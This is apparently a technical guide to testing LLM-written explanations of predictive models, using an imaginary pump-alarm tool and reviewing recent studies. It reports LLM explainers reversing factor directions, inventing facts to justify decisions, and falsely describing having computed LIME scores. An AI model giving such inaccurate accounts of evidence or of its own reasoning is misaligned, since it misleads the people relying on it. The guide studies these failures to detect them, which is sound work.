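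Frias used a small set of texts from a single project, and some embedding models did better than the audited one. When a paraphrase and a reversal shared equally many words with the original, the two best models rated the paraphrase as more similar about 79% to 90% of the time. But putting the best model into the audited tool did not fix it. Neither did a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which scored 0.83 on one set of texts and 0.53 on a separately written set, where 0.5 is chance. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that further training on artificial examples improves how embedding models handle negation, so the weakness may be fixable. Until a tester has shown such an improvement on explanations from the tool in question, embedding distance is best used only to find unusual runs to read, because a high average similarity can't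 rule out a reversal.

No general threshold separates good agreement from bad, so it is better to compare a model's agreement with agreement between people on the same task, where someone has measured it. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) compares lists of legal issues extracted from 50 court judgments using F1, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined length of both lists. Agreement was 78.3% between two runs of one model and 88.1% between two human experts. The gap was wider for the legal citations behind each issue, with 73.2% for the model and 97.1% for the experts.

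The mean F1 for the ten imaginary pump explanations is 87%. This is poor for a task that only requires reading the three largest numbers from a table, since two engineers given pump 7's attributions would probably agree every time. The score compares well with the figures for legal issues, but picking out issues in a judgment takes more interpretation.

### How many runs are enough

Rare errors set the sample size. If a tool contradicts its evidence in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs contain no contradiction is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

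p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n once n is 30 or more. Any true rate above the bound would have produced at least one contradiction in more than 95% of such tests.

| Runs with no contradiction | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Thirty runs without a contradiction are therefore weak evidence of reliability, because a tool that contradicted its evidence in one of every hundred explanations would still pass a 30-run test 74% of the time. A small sample also gives a very imprecise estimate of how often contradictions occur. One contradiction in ten runs, as in the pump example, is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%.

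These numbers matter because instability can be concentrated in a few places. Turner, Gulum and Kantardžić (*Assessing the Stability of LLM-Generated Explanations in Network Security via Repeated Sampling*, 2026) tested four open models, run on local computers, on 360 flows (records of traffic between machines) from UNSW-NB15, a public intrusion-detection dataset. Each model classified every flow and justified its decision 30 times, for 43,200 runs in all. The researchers measured the decisions' majority-vote accuracy and entropy, among other things. They also computed embeddings of the explanations and used the centroid, the average of a set of embeddings, to find texts that lay far from the rest.

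Models with strong single-run accuracy still differed in how repeatable their decisions and explanations were. Unstable explanations often appeared as isolated outliers on particular flows rather than as wide variation across the dataset. An average can hide these outliers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that explanations typically lie 0.05 from their centroid and that on five of the 360 flows a single run lies 0.90 away. The average distance over all runs rises only from 0.0500 to 0.0504. A report of a repeated-run test should give the largest distance as well as the mean, and someone should read the most distant texts. It should also count contradictions, because embeddings are poor at detecting reversed meanings and an explanation that gets a direction backwards may be close to the centroid.

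The bounds in the table also depend on how the tester spread the runs across cases. Three hundred clean runs on pump 7 set no limit on errors about pump 8. Thirty runs on each of ten pumps may not be equivalent to 300 independent tests either. If a certain kind of case triggers the error every time and other cases never do, repeat runs on the same pump add nothing, and the right bound is the 26% for ten clean runs. Tolay's 2026 paper *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, which measures the stability of SHAP values in intrusion detection, averages results within each case before comparing models, because comparisons that share a case are not independent.

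To find isolated outliers, a tester needs many cases, because only some are affected, and many runs per case, because an outlier may appear in only a few of them. A sensible compromise is to run each of several hundred cases a few times, then do a hundred or more new runs of any case that produced an odd explanation. The tester should calculate the error rate for a suspect case from the new runs alone, because including the run that raised the suspicion would exaggerate the rate.

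### Changes that should make no difference

Robustness tests use the same scores but alter the input between runs. The alteration has to be irrelevant, which a tester can check rather than assume. Tolay made small changes to network traffic features and kept only those that left the predicted class the same and, for attacks, moved the model's confidence by no more than 0.05. XGBoost's SHAP values mostly kept their order and direction, but the set of top few features changed more than it did for a single decision tree or a random forest (a model that averages many trees).

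For a narrated explanation, the tester should therefore recompute the attributions after each change, because the correct main reason may change with the table. To test the explainer alone, the tester can keep the table's values fixed and change something else, such as the pump's label or the order of the rows.

The best-known robustness figures for written explanations come from online shopping. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, had four models explain why a shop recommended a product to a customer, given the customer's purchase and browsing history. They then altered the history in one of five ways and requested the explanation again:

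- adding random products;
- shuffling the order of events;
- adding products from categories the customer rarely visited, as if someone else had used the account;
- replacing some of the history with products from other categories, as if the customer's tastes had changed;
- deleting ratings, dates or category names.

Each kind of change came in five strengths, which gave 500 pairs of explanations per model across 20 customers. Zhang and colleagues scored each pair from 0 to 1 by combining shared words, shared keywords, BLEU and similarity of length. The mean score was 0.509 overall and fell by only 1.7% from the mildest changes to the most severe. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.532, while the two smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion, scored 0.492.

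Workday, which sponsored the work, concludes in *Are AI Explanations Dependable?* that the models reacted to the presence of a change and not to its size. The experiment can't support that conclusion because it lacks a control. Zhang and colleagues do not report how similar two explanations of the same unaltered history were. Three of the similarity score's four components depend on exact words or word sequences, so ordinary rewording lowers the score. If two explanations of an unaltered history would also have scored about 0.52, the alterations had almost no effect, which would explain why the score barely changed with severity.

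The more severe changes were also relevant to the explanations. At full strength, the simulated change of taste replaced up to half of the history, and a good explanation of a recommendation should reflect that. Zhang and colleagues note that responsiveness is desirable when preferences really change. Their histories were also synthetic, drawn from 200 invented products and 100 invented customers, and Workday states that the study did not test workplace examples. The models are now old. The list of changes is a useful template for other fields, but the 0.5 figure does not predict how a tool that explains pump alarms would perform.

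The larger model's small advantage may also be specific to this score. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) tested, across 64,800 cases, explanations that pick out important words in the input, and found that they were 44% more stable at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

Adding a control takes little extra work. The tester runs the imaginary pump explainer ten times on the original request and ten times on a copy that calls the machine pump 12. Comparing each original explanation with each relabelled one gives 100 pairs. If the mean Jaccard similarity is 0.81 within each group and 0.80 across them, the label has no visible effect. If it is 0.81 within the groups and 0.55 across them, the label is changing the reasons. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the 20 explanations into two random groups many times and counts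 how often a gap that large appears.

### Changes that should make a difference

An explainer can pass every test so far by ignoring its evidence. For example, it might cite vibration, motor temperature and service hours for every pump, regardless of the attributions. Its repeated runs would agree perfectly, and relabelling the pump would not change the explanation. Agreement scores compare explanations only with one another, so a constant text always gets a perfect score. To detect this, the tester has to change the evidence enough that the explanation should change, then check that agreement is low.

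Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *DISSOLVR*, ran such a test on a system that predicts how much of a chemical will dissolve in a given liquid. The decision model is a large set of decision trees. Its explainer, a language model, writes a chemical explanation from the molecules' structures, SHAP values, paths through the trees and other outputs of the model. Because a language model already knows a good deal of chemistry, it might write a convincing explanation from the molecule alone. To test for this, Ramani and colleagues replaced the trained decision model with an untrained, randomly initialised copy, and used the same prompt template to generate explanations from both versions. Another language model then rated how far the two explanations agreed, from 1 to 5, on 30 samples.

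| What the judge compared | Mean agreement (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | 1.37 |
| Reasoning | 1.53 |
| Causes named | 1.90 |
| Completeness | 2.53 |
| Mean of these four | 1.83 |

Low agreement is a good result here, because the two accounts would have been much alike if the explainer had been reciting general chemistry. Ramani and colleagues also call the explanations strictly faithful to the evidence supplied, but the test does not establish this. An explainer that wrote something different on every run would also get low agreement, and the researchers report no comparison between two explanations from the same trained model. Randomising the model also changed the predicted solubility, so the explainer could have copied the new prediction and made up chemical reasons to suit it. This would lower the agreement on reasons as well as on the conclusion.

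A version of this check for the pump explainer avoids both problems and needs no second decision model. The tester swaps two attributions in the imaginary table, so that inlet pressure gets +0.31 and vibration gets −0.08. The sum is still +0.62 and the risk is still 0.82, so the conclusion should stay the same, but the main reason should change from vibration to inlet pressure. The three largest attributions now belong to inlet pressure, motor temperature and service hours. Running the explainer repeatedly on each table supplies the missing control.

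Three imaginary explainers, each citing three factors per text, would give these mean Jaccard similarities:

| Explainer | Between runs on the original table | Between the original and swapped tables |
|---|---|---|
| Always cites vibration, motor temperature and service hours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Picks three factors at random | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Cites the three largest attributions | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The constant explainer looks perfect in the middle column, and the random one has the lowest figure in the right column, where low agreement is supposed to be a good sign. Only the explainer that follows the table has a gap between the two columns. The gap shows that its text responds to the evidence, but the tester still has to read the text to check that it responds correctly, which here means that it now lists inlet pressure first and now says vibration lowers the risk.

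A real explainer may ignore the table only some of the time. For example, it might follow the table when the leading factor is a familiar cause of pump failure but cite vibration when the table looks odd. The test should therefore use several swaps, including some that produce tables an engineer would find implausible. An explanation that reports such a table correctly and adds that the pattern is unusual passes.

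## Checking the text against the evidence it was given

A narrated explanation can respond to its attribution table and still misreport it. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives an example from a credit-risk tool. The explainer wrote that a borrower's risk was high "due to their age, income, and home ownership status" and that taking out a venture loan increased it. According to the table in its prompt, age, income and the venture loan all lowered the risk. Three of the four claims that could be checked against the table had the wrong direction, and the text left out the size of the loan, which did raise the risk. The explanation reads well and puts the borrower in the right risk band, so someone without the table would have little reason to doubt it. This single worked case gives no error rate, but it shows why a tester has to compare the text with the table line by line.

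### Scoring one explanation

The comparison has three steps:

1. Rank the inputs in the attribution table by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign.
2. List each factor the text cites, with its claimed place in the order, its claimed direction and any value the text gives for it.
3. Compare each claim with the table, and divide the number of correct claims of each kind by the number made.

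In the published versions of this test, "value" means the input's own reading, such as a temperature in degrees, not its SHAP value. If a tool prints SHAP values, those need the same check.

Suppose the request for the imaginary pump also includes the sensor readings, and the explainer writes:

> Pump 7 is at high risk mainly because its motor is at 84 °C. Vibration, at 7.1 mm/s, is the second factor. Inlet pressure comes third, and at 1.8 bar it also raises the risk.

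| Cited factor | Reading | Direction claimed | Direction in table | Place claimed | Place in table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor temperature | Correct | Raises | Raises | 1 | 2 |
| Vibration | Correct | Raises | Raises | 2 | 1 |
| Inlet pressure | Correct | Raises | Lowers | 3 | 4 |
| Correct claims | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | | 0 of 3 | |

The rank score of zero is too harsh because it double counts mistakes. Swapping the first two factors produced two errors, and leaving out service hours moved inlet pressure up a place. *How good is my story?* warns about this problem and suggests Kendall's tau instead, which gives 0.33 here. The direction score is much higher than the rank score, but the reversed direction is the more dangerous error because it could send a fitter to the wrong part. Averaging the three scores would give 56% and hide these problems.

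None of the three scores directly penalises omissions. To measure these, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used coverage, the share of the table's total attribution (ignoring signs) that belongs to factors the text mentions. Their hospital system averaged 94%. The pump explanation covers 0.61 of 0.78, or 78%, but this figure counts inlet pressure in full even though the text reverses its effect.

### Who checks the extractor

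A person can list the claims in a few dozen explanations. For larger numbers, researchers use a second language model, the *extractor*, which reads each explanation and lists its claims in a fixed format. The extractor receives the names of the inputs but not the attributions, so it cannot copy the right answers. Ordinary code then compares the claims with the attributions.

The extractor can misread a text, so it needs testing too. *How good is my story?* tested its extractor, GPT-4o, on 60 faulty explanations, made by shuffling the SHAP values in 60 tables and having a model narrate them. GPT-4o caught all 60. It also flagged eight of 60 explanations that the researchers had written themselves. Seven of those contained mistakes or ambiguous wording, which left one false alarm among 53 sound texts. By the formula used earlier for contradictions, catching 60 out of 60 is compatible with missing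 up to 5% of faulty texts. Shuffled tables also tend to cause several errors at once, and a text with one small error may be harder to catch.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) checked 100 extractions by hand in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* and found 94 entirely correct. They chose an extractor from a company that supplied none of the explainers, because language models tend to favour text written by models in their own family.

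Different extractors can get different results from the same text, and some get different results when they read it again. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, five models each read the same 100 explanations five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5's readings gave a rank accuracy of 90.5% every time, while Llama 3.3's ranged from 84.7% to 87.5%. Taking a majority vote among the five models helped, but 18 misreadings remained, and in four of those all five models were wrong.

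Many misreadings came from vague wording. If one factor "slightly" improved the odds and the next gave a "minor" boost, it is unclear which mattered more. Calling a factor "the second most impactful" made the order easy to extract. An instruction to state each factor's rank would help both the planner reading about pump 7 and the extractor.

The hand-checked sample should include texts the extractor passed as well as texts it flagged. Reading only the flagged texts would reveal false alarms but not missed errors.

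### Which models misreport, and why

Van den Bulck and colleagues ran this check on explanations of why people were denied credit, denied a promotion, placed in compulsory remedial classes or rejected from law school. The credit dataset contains real loan applications from 1970s Germany. For the other three datasets, the researchers attached a hypothetical decision to a prediction, such as denying a promotion to an employee predicted to leave. They trained a random forest on each dataset, picked 100 people with an unfavourable result and computed exact SHAP values. They then gave five language models each person's details and three largest SHAP values, and had them explain the decision at temperature 0.

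The table gives value, direction and rank accuracy, in that order, as percentages.

| Dataset | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 98.9 / 98.0 / 84.0 | 100 / 92.7 / 93.0 | 90.0 / 81.0 / 72.3 | 96.1 / 60.5 / 74.0 | 91.7 / 67.8 / 70.3 |
| Saudi employees | 99.9 / 99.3 / 96.3 | 100 / 98.0 / 81.0 | 98.0 / 92.3 / 85.0 | 94.6 / 64.0 / 87.3 | 93.0 / 71.7 / 79.3 |
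| Students | 96.9 / 97.7 / 97.7 | 99.5 / 91.7 / 93.7 | 95.3 / 88.0 / 83.3 | 93.0 / 71.0 / 57.3 | 93.5 / 72.1 / 63.0 |
| Law school | 99.8 / 99.3 / 91.7 | 99.7 / 95.3 / 94.7 | 98.2 / 97.3 / 81.3 | 99.5 / 89.2 / 71.3 | 93.7 / 92.8 / 78.3 |
| All | 98.9 / 98.6 / 92.4 | 99.8 / 94.4 / 90.6 | 95.0 / 89.7 / 80.5 | 95.5 / 71.2 / 72.5 | 92.9 / 76.2 / 72.8 |

Every model copied at least 90% of the values correctly, so a tester who checks only the numbers will find most explanations sound. The models differed far more on directions, of which the two smallest got about a quarter wrong and the best got 1.4% wrong. Stronger models have since appeared, but an organisation may still prefer to run a small model on its own server to keep its data private. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that this choice can reduce accuracy.

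In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a favourable factor as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements *plausible falsehoods*, because they sound reasonable but contradict the table. They traced these statements to two mechanisms.

In the first, the model writes what would usually be expected instead of what the table shows. Having one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour in every Saudi case. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 explanations, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. For the pump, suppose recently serviced pumps fail more often in the utility's data, perhaps because of faulty repairs. The table would then show that few hours since service raised the risk, but a weak explainer might write that they lowered it.

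In the second, the model distorts the facts to justify the outcome. The researchers flagged any student whose predicted risk of failing exceeded 0.1, so in a third of the student cases, the student received remedial classes even though the leading factors all pointed towards passing. When asked to explain these decisions, two models told students who had never failed a class that they had struggled in the past. GPT-4o mini went further in the employee data and misreported the inputs themselves, telling people with outside job offers that they had received few. A utility that sets a low alarm threshold would create the same situation, because some flagged pumps would have no reading that raised their risk. The model explaining the alarm needs to be allowed to say when this is the case.

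These errors affect some groups more than others. Far more of the women than of the men had one to five years of experience, and GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important factor right for 37% of women and 70% of men. Young employees had the same problem, and relabelling them as older left their score almost unchanged, so the gap came from the other inputs rather than from how the person was labelled. In a pumping station, one make of pump could get a wrong explanation nearly every time while the average over all pumps looked good. The tester should therefore break the scores down by equipment type.

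A test set of typical cases will contain few tables that trigger either mechanism, so the tester has to add some. *How good is my story?* made them by reversing every direction in the table, then scored the resulting text against the original table. An explainer that narrated the reversed table as accurately as normal ones would have scored around 4%. The four models scored between 15% and 31%, so they had changed many of the directions back to the ones that made sense. They did this most with a student's past failures, which the reversed table presented as helpful. All four models are now old, but the same test takes minutes to run on a new one.

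### Reasons the table cannot check

Explainers often add reasons that are not in the evidence they were given. In "Vibration of 7.1 mm/s raises the risk because it points to a worn bearing", the first part can be checked against the imaginary table, but nothing in the table supports or contradicts the diagnosis of a worn bearing. The text could score 100% on value, direction and rank and still lead a fitter to replace a sound bearing.

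*How good is my story?* tested an automatic check for these additions based on *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. The researchers rewrote 47 assumptions to make them unreasonable, and perplexity rose for all but five. But the check failed on explanations of reversed tables, where the assumptions should have been worse. The assumptions' perplexity rose for some models and fell for others, probably because the explainers worded implausible claims plausibly. A pilot for *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* also found perplexity uninformative. The remaining options are to have an engineer review the added reasons, or to forbid them in the prompt and check that the explainer complies.

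### Repairing a faulty text

If code can find an error before anyone reads the explanation, the tool can try to fix it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* describes a loop that does this. An evaluator extracts the claims, compares them with the table and identifies the faulty factor and the kind of error. A critic looks up the right answer and writes an instruction, such as "change this factor's effect from positive to negative". The explainer then rewrites the text, and the loop repeats until the evaluator finds no errors or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. The critic can be a language model or a fixed rule that fills in the correction from the table. Some versions add an editor, a language model that suggests ways to improve the flow of the text.

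The researchers started from 100 explanations of predictions about exams, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. They had deliberately chosen the worst of four batches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the evaluator flagged these numbers of explanations:

| Version of the loop | Before | After one rewrite | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator only | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Evaluator and language-model critic | 30 | 13 | 9 |
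| Evaluator and rule-based critic | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Language-model critic and editor | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Rule-based critic and editor | 30 | 22 | 25 |

The first rewrite brought most of the gain. When the researchers allowed nine rewrites, with the rule-based critic, most models levelled off after two.

The evaluator-only version did best here because Claude could find the right answer in its prompt without help. DeepSeek-V3.2 often could not, and after two rewrites it still had 14 flagged explanations with the evaluator alone, compared with five with a language-model critic. The rule-based critic is a sensible default because it performed about as well as the language-model critic across the five models tested and costs nothing to run.

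The editor undid much of the repair. It suggested grouping the favourable factors together, which improved the flow but meant that the factors were no longer in order of importance. The text therefore needs to be checked against the table again after any edit for style, whether by a person or a program.

The final scores in this experiment come from the same model that guided the rewriting. If that model misses an error, the error stays in the text and the score counts the text as correct. The researchers considered such misses rare and did not look for them, but they did check for false alarms. After nine rewrites, 27 explanations across the five models were still flagged, and in 23 of these the extractor had misread an acceptable text. A utility that adopts such a loop should score the finished explanations with a different extractor or by hand. It also needs a fallback for texts that still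 fail, such as showing the planner the table itself.

### Why a high rating is not accuracy

Asking a judge to rate an explanation is quicker than listing its claims. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used ratings to find out which design choices matter. The study used the same household electricity data as the group's later experiments on whether such explanations are useful. It combined four forecasting models, three language models and eight prompts with either SHAP values, attributions from LIME (a method that fits a simple model around the case) or no attributions. Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated the resulting 660 explanations from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

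The table shows roughly how much of the variation in ratings each choice accounted for.

| Choice | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 20% | 25% | 50% | 38% |
| Prompt | 14% | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Forecasting model | 0% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Attributions supplied | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The choice of language model mattered most. Among the prompting methods, writing seven drafts and merging them scored highest, averaging 4.44, but a plain instruction scored 4.35 using about a seventh of the tokens. The forecasting-model row leaves out the classical statistical method SARIMAX, which the researchers analysed separately. The explanations for SARIMAX got the lowest ratings, even though its formula is open to inspection. It also forecast better than two of the other three models by one common measure of fit.

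Rated accuracy was almost the same with SHAP attributions (4.53), LIME attributions (4.57) and no attributions (4.49). Without attributions, any explanation of which inputs pushed the forecast up or down is a guess. The ratings don't reflect this because the judges were instructed to assess only the information supplied and not to penalise what was missing. An explanation could therefore earn full marks for correctly repeating the forecast and last week's consumption, even if the reasons it gave were guesses.

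The overall ratings can also favour style. DeepSeek-R1's explanations averaged 4.66 and GPT-4o's 4.29, but their accuracy ratings were nearly equal, at 4.71 and 4.73. DeepSeek-R1's whole lead came from relevance and helpfulness, and it was also one of the two judges. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the judges' scores to limit this bias and acknowledge that some may remain. Their results are a reasonable guide to which explanations read well, but a tester still has to check the evidence to know whether an explanation gives the right direction for pump 7's inlet pressure.

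### Fixed templates

A template avoids most of these errors. Ordinary code could fill in the following sentence from the imaginary pump's table:

> Main factor raising the risk: vibration (7.1 mm/s). Second: motor temperature (84 °C). Inlet pressure (1.8 bar) lowers the risk.

Unless the code has a bug, the order, directions and values will match the table for every pump, so no extractor is needed. But people like template text less. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) used 20 questions that users had asked about credit and diabetes predictions, and compared the original template answers with new ones from an OpenAI model. Nine experts and 11 laypeople rated both on five-point scales.

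| Average rating | Template | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, experts | 2.94 | 4.19 |
| Usefulness, laypeople | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness, experts | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Factual correctness, laypeople | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness of SHAP answers, experts | 4.55 | 2.35 |

Both groups preferred the generated answers overall, though experts noticed that these were less accurate, especially about SHAP values. Laypeople rated the two kinds of answer about equally correct, with no significant difference, and preferred the generated SHAP answers despite the errors.

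These numbers are uncertain. Only five of the questions concerned SHAP, and the experts' SHAP averages rest on 20 ratings each. Even among the three experts who agreed most, agreement on factual correctness was only 0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is another reason to check facts against the table rather than by rating. The templates were also rather technical, and better-written ones might have narrowed the gap in usefulness.

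The errors came partly from how the researchers presented the evidence. They gave the model a text description of a bar chart whose axis they had flipped to suit lay readers, and the model sometimes interpreted the colours in their usual sense. When the evidence was a written argument from a medical or financial source, experts rated the generated answers about as correct as the templates (4.60 against 4.52). A prompt for the pump explainer should therefore state "inlet pressure lowers the risk" in words. The tool could also use a template for the factors and their directions and a language model for follow-up questions, so that only the generated part would need the extractor.

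### When the table itself is wrong

All these scores rest on the assumption that the attribution table is correct. *How good is my story?* states that its scores are informative about the decision model only if the SHAP table describes that model faithfully. An explanation that retells the table perfectly also repeats every fault in it, including a main reason that would change if SHAP drew different background rows.

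*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) shows how large such a fault can be. The researchers computed SHAP values for 116 features inside a language model, then altered the features and measured how the output changed. In the simpler of two set-ups, the size of a feature's SHAP value correlated at 0.26 with the size of its measured effect. The correlation for direction was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The more complex set-up gave a similar result. Features inside a language model are very different from pump sensors, so these figures do not carry over to a maintenance tool. But an explainer that copied every SHAP direction correctly would have scored 100% for direction accuracy, and its readers would have learned almost nothing about which way each feature pushed the output.

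## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the decision

A model's explanation of its own decision has no attribution table to check against, so the tester changes a factor the explanation cites, reruns the decision and sees whether the outcome changes.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Pawar and colleagues, whose prompt formats came up earlier, calculated two scores for each factor. If y is the model's original decision, the scores for a factor f are

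necessity(f) = (trials where changing only f gives a decision other than y) / (valid trials)

sufficiency(f) = (trials where keeping f and removing the other changeable factors still gives y) / (valid trials)

Suppose the imaginary utility drops its decision model, gives a language model pump 7's five sensor readings and asks it to choose between "inspect now" and "wait". The model chooses "inspect now" and cites vibration, motor temperature and hours since service, in that order. The tester replaces each reading in turn with a contrasting one, three times each. The tester then keeps one reading at a time and marks the other four "unknown".

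| Factor | Place in explanation | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Motor temperature | 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Hours since service | 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Inlet pressure | Not cited | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Air temperature | Not cited | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A model would behave roughly like this if it called for an inspection of any strongly vibrating pump unless the inlet pressure was normal. Changing the pressure would then reverse the decision, but the pressure alone would never trigger an inspection. The explanation leaves out the pressure and cites service hours, which made no difference. A planner who believed it might service the pump and expect the alarm to clear.

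The tester also has to score the uncited factors, because checking only the order of the cited ones would miss the problem. This explanation cites vibration, motor temperature and service hours in the same order as their necessity scores, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1, the highest possible value. For three untied factors, the correlation is 1 minus a quarter of the summed squared differences in rank.

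Three trials per factor are too few to settle a single case. By the formula used earlier for contradictions, zero changes in three trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. If inlet pressure and service hours had equal influence, both changes would still occur in the inlet pressure trials one time in five. The decision may also vary when the data stay the same. In the earlier example, the model chose "wait" in three of 30 runs on the original data. At that rate, three trials would include at least one "wait" 27% of the time, so motor temperature's score could be due to this variation alone. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that faithfulness tests should allow for this variation instead of treating one run as definitive. The tester can do so by running the unchanged request alongside the changed ones and using 30 or more trials for any factor that a planner might act on.

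### How well cited factors match measured influence

Pawar and colleagues applied the scores to their adviser and risk tasks, with 100 synthetic cases in each. In the adviser task, the model chose from 13 advisers for a client profile with 18 fields. In the risk task, it gave a rating from 1 to 5, and each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt or a request for illegal advice. In both tasks, the model cited three factors from the fixed list. The researchers count eight models, but four are GPT-5.4 at different reasoning settings, so half the results in every average come from GPT-5.4. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

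| Average over the eight | Adviser task | Risk task |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A random order would average a correlation of 0, so the stated order carries some information. Results varied widely between models: in the risk task, the correlation with necessity was 0.014 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These averages leave out responses whose three cited factors all had the same score, because the correlation is undefined for them. The omitted responses may include some of the worst explanations, since a response that cites three factors with no effect gets three scores of zero.

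The instructions told the models to consider both properties the test would measure: necessity (whether the outcome would change if a factor were different) and sufficiency (whether the factor alone would determine the outcome). But the models could give only one ranking. In the adviser task, ranking the cited factors by necessity and by sufficiency produced orders that correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, so no single ranking could have matched both well.

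In the adviser task, the 57.6% figure overstates how often the model overlooked a factor that mattered more than one it cited. The comparison sets the highest of 15 uncited scores against the lowest of three cited ones, and each score rests on only three trials. If all 18 fields had a true necessity of 0.5, an uncited field would outscore a cited one in about 98% of responses, even though no other choice of three would have been better. The risk task has the opposite problem, because a prompt with three or four risky passages usually leaves at most one uncited. A utility that copies this test should identify the strongest uncited factor in one set of trials and score it again in a fresh set.

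Averages over whole groups of factors show a similar pattern. In the adviser task, the first factor a model cited was more necessary to the decision, on average, than the third (mean necessity of 0.731 versus 0.482). The highest-scoring uncited factor averaged 0.698, though picking it for its high score inflates that figure too. Models also don't always cite the most influential factors most often. In the risk task, they cited jailbreak attempts most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the score.

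More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to cite but did not steadily improve how it ordered them. In the table below, an omission is a response in which an uncited factor had a higher sufficiency score than the lowest-scoring cited factor.

| Reasoning effort | Omissions, risk task | Omissions, adviser task | Order against necessity, adviser task | Order against sufficiency, adviser task |
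|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 25% | 76% | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| Low | 12% | 60% | 0.428 | 0.515 |
| Medium | 9% | 48% | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| High | 3% | 40% | 0.353 | 0.498 |

In the adviser task, Opus 4.6 chose factors better than Sonnet 5, leaving out a factor with higher necessity less often (51% against 64%), but Sonnet 5 put its cited factors in a better order. Prompts that made the models critique and revise their reasons, or imagine the effect of changes, brought no consistent improvement. A higher reasoning setting is worth trying for the pump tool, but the utility would have to measure any gain on its own cases.

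### Self-explanations against calculated ones

A tester who doubts a model's own reasons could instead calculate attributions for it by changing its input many times and recording its decisions. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records, such as two shops' listings for a camera, describe the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and a small Llama model made these decisions on ten datasets. Each model also scored the importance of every field and proposed a *counterfactual*, an altered pair of records that would reverse its decision.

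The researchers asked for explanations using three types of prompt: a plain instruction, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt with ten worked examples. Rankings of the same fields often differed between prompts. Kendall's tau was mostly between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. A maintenance planner could therefore get a different main reason after a developer changed only the prompt.

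To measure faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues removed the highest-scored fields in steps of 10%, up to 90%, and tracked how well the model matched records. If the scores are right, performance drops sharply early on, so the area under the performance curve is small. Self-explanations had areas from 0.15 to 0.32, while calculated explanations stayed below 0.1. The counterfactuals the model proposed reversed the decision 63% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for calculated ones.

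The calculated methods had an advantage in these tests. CERTA, which scored 100% on every dataset, builds a counterfactual by copying in values from another record until the decision flips, so it is almost certain to pass a test of whether the decision flips. The results suggest that measuring a model's behaviour predicts that behaviour better than asking the model does. A counterfactual also needs to be small, since replacing the whole record would reverse most decisions without explaining them. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore scores both closeness to the original input and whether the edit flips the prediction.

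Claude's importance scores appeared far less faithful when its decision was wrong. With the plain prompt, the area was 0.471 larger for wrong decisions than for right ones, though worked examples reduced the gap to 0.090. This would be worrying because readers most need to understand wrong decisions, but the gap may be partly due to the measure itself. It tracks matching performance, and removing the fields that caused a wrong answer can make the answer right, which raises the curve and makes a good explanation appear unfaithful.

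Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually described running LIME, with formulas, although several of its answers labelled the values as placeholders. Claude described using a rule of thumb instead of running the full method. Llama described a different procedure from one record to the next. None of the models had carried out a formal calculation. If the pump tool prints "vibration: 0.7" in a self-explanation, the number is generated text rather than a measurement.

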